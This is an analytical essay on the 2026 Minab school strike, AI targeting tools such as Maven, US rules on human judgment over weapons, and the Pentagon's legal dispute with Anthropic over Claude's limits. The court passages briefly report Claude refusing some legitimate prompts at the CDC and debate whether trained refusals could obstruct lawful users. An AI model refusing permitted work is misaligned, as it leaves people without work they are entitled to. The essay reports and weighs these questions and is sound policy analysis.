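Officers at Central Command drew up the coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated data, according to a report summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026). Alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, but senior commanders ignored them for "expediency", according to three CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The site then became one of the targets recommended for the first day. Reviewers at each stage remained confident that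 it was a military site. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed it, and the rules did not require such a review.

The attack came on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week. Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, an aggregator's copy of an early report. Satellite images showed at least six precise hits inside the neighbouring naval compound and another on the school. Later investigations found that two Tomahawk cruise missiles had struck the school or its grounds. A preschool teacher told Drop Site News that she had her pupils shelter under their desks after the first explosion, then led them outside after the next one and saw the school in flames. The journalist Jeremy Scahill recounts her story in an interview, WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

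Estimates of the number of dead have fallen over time. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a copy of a CNN report, gives 182, including at least 168 children by state media's count. NPR reported at least 165 in March, according to Michigan Public (2026), while Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. In early April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, which DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks down as follows:

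- 120 pupils
- 26 teachers
- 7 parents
- the unborn child of a pregnant teacher
- a school bus driver
- a technician from a nearby clinic

Drop Site News also reports 156 deaths, though it may have relied partly on the prosecutor. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The prosecutor's figure comes from a government at war with the United States, but it is lower than the earlier official claims, and an itemised list is easier to check. Human Rights Watch matched some names on earlier lists with those on body bags and coffins. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many reports called the school a girls' school.

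### An investigation without a report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources. On 7 March Trump told reporters, without offering evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, ProPublica reported. By 11 March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation.

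A general from outside Central Command led the independent investigation into the school strike and submitted his findings in April. CNN's account, relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, says that the command then wanted to examine mistakes going back years. It also gave only a few officers access to the interviews with those involved, although commanders who were still bombing Iran could have learned from them. By early July nobody had ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual full review of the strike. One source said that the Pentagon feared another embarrassment like the one in 2025, when the agency's assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. Another said that the review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation.

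Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was nearly finished and promised an unclassified version of the report. In October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report back until after the elections of 3 November. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, and it had released nothing by 26 November. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the report within 30 days of its completion, but that deadline does not help much while officials can say the investigation is unfinished.

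The public therefore knows of the findings only through leaks. The causes given in the leaks are flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI. A UN fact-finding mission, whose conclusions are not binding, separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people. It concluded that the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence".

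### Whether AI played a part

The leaked finding is that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. Nothing published suggests that software decided by itself to bomb a school. Palantir told Bloomberg that it had no duty to vouch for the data or to spot flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract guarantees.

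Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to disqualify it. The company could apparently have built this earlier if the Pentagon had asked. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. The check can be simple. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public maps, and Google Earth had shown a play area at the school since 2017.

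The leaks from Bloomberg's and CNN's sources are hard to reconcile. If both are accurate, senior commanders bypassed a warning from a targeting platform, while other staff waited for a warning from Maven that never came. The reports do not say whether the platform was part of Maven. Bypassing an alert is close to the opposite of automation bias, so in the same strike commanders may have trusted one program too little while other staff trusted another too much.

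An outdated record could have led to these children's deaths even without AI. In 1999 NATO's planners had three weeks and no such software, and they still bombed an embassy because nobody had updated its address. Maven's main effect was probably to increase the number of old records that staff could turn into strikes within days. Suppose that one database entry in 500 wrongly describes a civilian building as military. A list of 100 targets would contain 0.2 such errors on average, and a list of 1,000 would contain two. More people would die with the longer list, even though the software would be no less accurate.

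It is unknown what part, if any, Claude played in the Minab strike. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what role AI had played in identifying the school, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the inquiry continued. Two senior Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, later cited the strike as an example of AI misuse, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Their letter says that "if" the military killed schoolchildren on a chatbot's faulty advice, Americans have a right to know, but it does not establish that a chatbot was involved.

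### The people who might have asked

In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general published an evaluation of the specialists and data systems that were supposed to reduce civilian deaths. The evaluation began in 2024, before the war, and did not investigate Minab. It assessed a plan from August 2022 with 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025.

According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025. Some of the delay dated from the Biden administration. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were primarily responsible for the actions until December 2024.

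In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision on them by April 2026, but officials acted as if he had. They stopped holding steering committee meetings, reassigned or lost many staff, and ended funding for a data platform that had been on track to open on 1 October 2025. One combatant command had largely given up its civilian-harm work by March 2025. None of the 11 objectives was complete at the deadline. A defence secretary can evidently change how commanders review targets without signing an order, if his subordinates think they know what he wants.

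The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. Just Security argues that the same findings prove the department is already breaking the law. Joint Staff and combatant command officials told the evaluators that the cuts increased the risk to missions and to American personnel. The under secretary for policy refused to draw up a plan to ensure compliance. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that final decisions were pending and that the department remained committed to minimising civilian harm and obeying the law.

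Cooper confirmed to Congress that Central Command's civilian-harm team had been cut from ten people to one. On the day of a hearing in May, he dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said that the United States had no means of corroborating reported strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) points out that the unfunded data platform could have helped corroborate them. A former head of harm assessment at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre told the magazine that the inspector general had still understated the damage.

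Officials told Bloomberg only that a review by one of these specialists could have reduced the risk to the school. Even with the nine missing specialists, a team of ten could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in a few days, and they might have accepted the database entry as everyone else did. But their job was to ask who lived or worked near a target, and asking that might have led someone to look at a newer photograph.

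### Was the approval nominal?

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on AI in targeting. Witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because the person pressing an approval button may not have checked anything (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

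Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, goes further and argues that the armed forces want minimal human involvement. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026), she cites an American and Israeli claim to have hit 4,000 targets in four days. Her evidence that officers approve strikes in seconds comes from Gaza, and no comparable testimony from American reviewers has appeared. Feldstein's warning that operators have very little time to review each target is more cautious, and the claimed rate of 1,000 targets a day supports it.

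The Pentagon responds that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Its revised targeting doctrine also leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. The leaks about Minab do not contradict this account, since people reviewed the site at several stages and senior commanders reportedly chose to bypass the warnings.

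But the claim establishes only that people had the authority to decide. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions for meaningful control, like Roff and Moyes's, also require accurate information about the target, which the Minab reviewers did not have. The reviewers may have worked conscientiously and still contributed almost nothing, because they all started from the same wrong entry. It is fair to call their approval "nominal", although the word may not fit the approval of the many sites that really were military.

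If commanders made every decision, someone decided to use intelligence that the system had flagged as years out of date, and the Pentagon should be able to name that person and explain the choice. If approval was nominal, more responsibility lies with those who set the pace, cut the staff and bought software without a check for old data. In either case, outsiders need records of how long reviewers spent on each target, what evidence they opened and how many of Maven's recommendations they rejected, but such records may not exist. Hehir writes that when the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it could not determine whether anyone had used AI.

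## American rules on human judgment and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not apply to software like Maven, which recommends targets but does not attack them. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and Donald Trump ordered another revision in June 2026. By then his administration was fighting the AI company Anthropic in two courts. It had penalised the company for limiting how the armed forces could use its software.

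### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Officials who promise that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions promise more than the directive requires.

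The directive is more specific about how people must be able to limit a weapon. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for more input. Operators must be able to see what it is doing and switch its functions on and off, and testers must try it against realistic enemies trying to defeat it. A commander could therefore exercise judgment hours before an attack, by deciding where and for how long a drone may search for targets to attack.

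This is close to the definition of meaningful human control that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2015. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the policy, according to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), and Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision. Their standard, like the UN's "context-appropriate" wording, lets the officials who apply it decide that very little judgment is appropriate.

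### Which weapons need senior approval

Whether a weapon needs senior approval depends mostly on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The hypothetical British drone that hunts any tank of one type in a valley is therefore an autonomous weapon under the directive. British policy makes it easier to argue that the officer has chosen the target.

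The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before the armed forces field it, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Each panel has two civilians and one military officer, and any member can stop the weapon by withholding approval.

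In the first review, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. In the second, they look at test results, training and a full legal review, and check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon needs another review if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it well outside the earlier approval. This could matter a great deal for models that engineers keep retraining, such as Ukraine's, but someone has to decide when the changes are substantial enough to require a new review.

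| Weapon or software | How the directive treats it | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that completes an attack on a truck its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous weapon | Not required |
| A supervised system that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship or base | Autonomous weapon, exempt as local defence | Not required |
| A supervised system that defends an uncrewed vessel against enemy equipment | Autonomous weapon, exempt | Not required |
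| A system that selects enemy equipment to disable without lethal or physical force | Autonomous weapon, exempt | Not required |
| A drone that hunts any tank of one model | Autonomous weapon | Required before development and before fielding |
| Software that ranks targets for staff | Not a weapon | Outside the directive |
| An autonomous cyber tool | Excluded by name | Outside the directive |

The exemption for local defence suits machine-speed engagements, but it covers only attacks on equipment, so it depends on the machine being able to tell a missile from a crewed aircraft. Patriot's software mistook the British Tornado for a missile in 2003, yet a supervised Patriot battery defending a base would probably qualify for the exemption today. Exempt weapons must still be tested and allow for human judgment, but the senior officials don't have to check that they meet these requirements.

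In "cases of urgent military need" the deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews at the request of one of the senior officials. The requirement for human judgment still applies, but the reviewers no longer check whether the weapon meets it, just when the armed forces are most eager to use the weapon.

It is unclear how often the process has been used. In 2019 a spokesman told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had needed one or the Pentagon had waived it. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that an official told campaigners in January 2023 that he could not comment on individual systems. The group wants more openness about who decides that a review is necessary. The review may be as rigorous as CSIS says, but it has little effect if few weapons go through it.

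### Why Maven falls outside

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". If software inside a weapon finds targets and suggests them to an operator, the directive treats it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which doesn't need senior review. The directive doesn't apply to the same software when it runs on a staff officer's computer.

The strike on the school in Minab shows how an entire attack can go ahead without review. Maven only helped staff rank sites, so it was outside the directive. A Tomahawk missile flying to coordinates people have chosen is at most a semi-autonomous weapon, so it was exempt. The directive did not require any senior official to ask whether staff using Maven would have enough information and time to judge 1,000 targets.

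The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, also address some of these issues. They apply to its AI in general and call for auditable data sources and testing within "explicit, well-defined uses". Minab suggests that such principles are not enough unless a named official must reject any system that doesn't meet them.

A reasonable argument for leaving the boundary where it is is that armed forces use databases, maps and spreadsheets in almost every strike, and three senior officials can't review them all. But a narrower rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks targets. In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions, because people disagree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. A clearer definition of autonomy would help with drones like those in Ukraine, but it would not cover Maven,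 because a person still orders each strike. To cover Maven, the Pentagon would also have to widen the directive's scope.

### An overdue update

Trump ordered the new revision on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure that the armed forces adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

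The memorandum defines the chain of command as the succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". It describes a line of accountability from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the troops. These passages concern civilian control, and the memorandum covers human control in much less detail. It never uses the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions human oversight only to accuse America's competitors of neglecting it. It does require "controllability", meaning that people can monitor a system and correct it, but a weapon that attacks on its own while someone watches could meet that requirement.

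Hegseth could comply by keeping the present standard and adding rules on accountability, or by naming the commander responsible for each autonomous weapon and dropping the language on judgment. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned the firm's clients that the update might radically change the American approach.

A news search on 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no updated directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without announcing it, as it did with its new targeting doctrine in April.

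The memorandum also requires agencies to use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report them to two of the president's assistants. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but these rules address the kind of dispute the administration was having with the company.

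### AI that acts while people monitor

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual of April 2026 replaces earlier versions, but the latest public edition is still the one from 2018. Bloomberg obtained the new text, and NDTV carried its report. The manual describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. A new chapter describes a future with systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

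These forecasts don't authorise anyone to field such a weapon, which would still need approval under Directive 3000.09 unless exempt. But software the directive doesn't cover could initiate actions sooner, such as adding a building to a target list or sending a drone to look at it.

The manual warns the armed forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and says that automation cannot replace human thinking. It also says that dependence on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't provide them. The directive that might provide them is overdue.

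Some commanders are cautious too. Admiral Frank Bradley directed the boat strike of 2 September 2025 and now leads U.S. Special Operations Command. He told a conference that he could imagine AI deciding which targets to hit, but said people would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

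### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. Much of the order sets out facts that neither side contested.

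Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for many military purposes, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these terms for a while. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

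That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months trading emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. (Michael is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.)

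Amodei had different reasons for the two limits. He said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that Congress had written the existing law before AI changed what was possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The company also objected on moral grounds, saying that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

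On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which extended the demand to the whole industry. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

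### What the government did

Amodei refused on 26 February. He said that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He barred everyone who does business with the armed forces from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The war with Iran began the following day, and Claude was reportedly still running inside Maven.

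Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Michael. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which would be a serious challenge to civilian control if true.

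The evidence for the first charge was poor. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not shut it down, change it or see what the Pentagon asked it. There is stronger evidence for the "approval role". In a later declaration, Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic had offered this as a way to relax its rules. But an officer would have had to ask the company for permission during an attack, which would have turned a limit agreed in advance into a decision about one operation. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any wider role.

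The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. Lin thought nobody who really feared sabotage would have done either.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws at once, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
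|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, enacted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | Honest limits in a contract are not sabotage | Training a model to refuse tasks can count as "manipulating" it |
| Free speech and due process | The government violated both | The court rejected both claims |

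Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions and "no quarrel" with the conclusions reached in California about the other law. He found that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive, because the word "manipulate" can describe an honest act, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as saying that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

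The judges also focused on different features of the product. Lin emphasised that the limits on the Pentagon were only written terms, which the company had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas emphasised that Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks. A trained refusal could obstruct an officer without anyone at Anthropic knowing. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude similarly refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggested malice.

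Katsas's reading gives a defence secretary a lot of discretion. AI companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so a secretary could probably call many of these companies a supply chain risk if he distrusted them. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, however, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models.

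In practice the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The Washington ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the federal government, and the California ruling rejected the wider ban on contractors' dealings with it. On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

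### The case for the government

Voters can remove a president who uses force badly, but not the head of a software company. If a supplier decides which lawful operations its product may support, it has taken a small part of a power that the Constitution gives to elected officials. The Pentagon also buys from many companies. If ten suppliers contributed software to one targeting system and each set its own limits, a commander would have to know all ten sets of terms, and the most restrictive company would often decide what the system could do.

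The military can also become dependent on a supplier. A supplier has little leverage before a sale but more afterwards, because replacing software that staff use every day takes months, as the six-month phase-out shows. If the company changes its terms during a war, or its model refuses an unusual but lawful task, soldiers may die. Joel Thayer, a fellow at a pro-Trump think tank who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital system "reserves control over lawful military uses". But he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

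Defenders of the Pentagon can add that "all lawful uses" still excludes a great deal, because the law of war binds commanders regardless of the contract and the directive requires human judgment. On this view, Anthropic was adding a private rule to an area that public rules already covered.

### The case for the supplier

Amodei's best argument is that Anthropic's staff know Claude well, since they trained it and have studied how it fails. If a manufacturer warned that its missile went off course in heavy rain, few people would call the warning an attempt to run the war. Anthropic believed that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human involvement, and it said so before anyone had tried to use it that way.

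A company is also free not to sell. Feaver's "right to be wrong" describes what officers owe political leaders, and Anthropic's employees are not officers. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have left elected leaders free to build the weapon with someone else's model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but held that punishing a company for criticising the government was unlawful.

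The phrase "all lawful uses" also offered less protection than it seemed to. The law of war does not specifically require a person to select each target, and Directive 3000.09 is only a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. About three months after the sanctions, Trump ordered the directive rewritten. A supplier that had relied on it to keep people involved would have had no say in the new version.

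This case has weaknesses too. A limit based on the model's unreliability should end when the model becomes reliable, and Anthropic would have decided when that happened. Its objection to mass surveillance depended much less on how well Claude worked. A company also has commercial reasons to look principled, and Anthropic's refusal won it a lot of publicity. If one company sold the only adequate model, its refusal would restrict the government far more than Anthropic's did in 2026.

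### What civilian control settles

If elected leaders and a supplier disagree about whether to carry out a lawful strike, civilian control means the leaders decide. Anthropic said so too, though its idea of exceptions by phone was hard to reconcile with that principle. But a limit that both sides agree on before any operation differs from a veto over a strike. It resembles a standing limit, except that a company proposed it and the government can reject it by buying elsewhere.

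Civilian control does not settle whether the product works. Goldfarb and Lindsay distinguish between prediction and judgment. If tests showed that a model misidentified one target in 100, it would pick about ten wrong targets over 1,000 attacks. The supplier probably knows more than anyone about that error rate, which is a matter of prediction, but the government is accountable for judging whether ten mistakes are acceptable and lawful. That is a good reason to require suppliers to disclose what they know about failures. It does not justify forcing them to sell for every use, and even less does it justify a president punishing them for refusing.

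Nor does civilian control guarantee that a person decides on each attack, as Trabucco's imaginary drone showed.

### The part left to Congress

In his post of 27 February, Trump said that decisions about how the armed forces fight belong to the commander-in-chief and "the tremendous leaders I appoint". But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and Congress controls their funding. Supporting civilian control therefore doesn't necessarily mean leaving everything to the president.

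Congress's 2010 law refers to "an adversary" and its 2018 law to "any person", a difference that helped the Pentagon win in Washington after losing in California. Congress could amend either law to specify whether a supplier's open restrictions count as a risk. The 2010 law also requires the defence secretary to explain a designation to congressional committees and to find that milder measures are not reasonably available. In his letters to the committees, Hegseth did not describe any milder measures he had considered.

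Congress could also write the standard of human judgment into law, so that a deputy secretary could waive it only if the law allowed. It could extend senior review to software that nominates targets, and require the Pentagon to publish how many weapons it has reviewed, exempted or excused. These measures would not require members of Congress to approve individual strikes.

The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command is a more immediate test. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a four-star headquarters that would bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. Such a command needs congressional authorisation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to consult Congress by the end of December, send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working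 by 1 October. The memo's mission statement is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. Under the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary laws.
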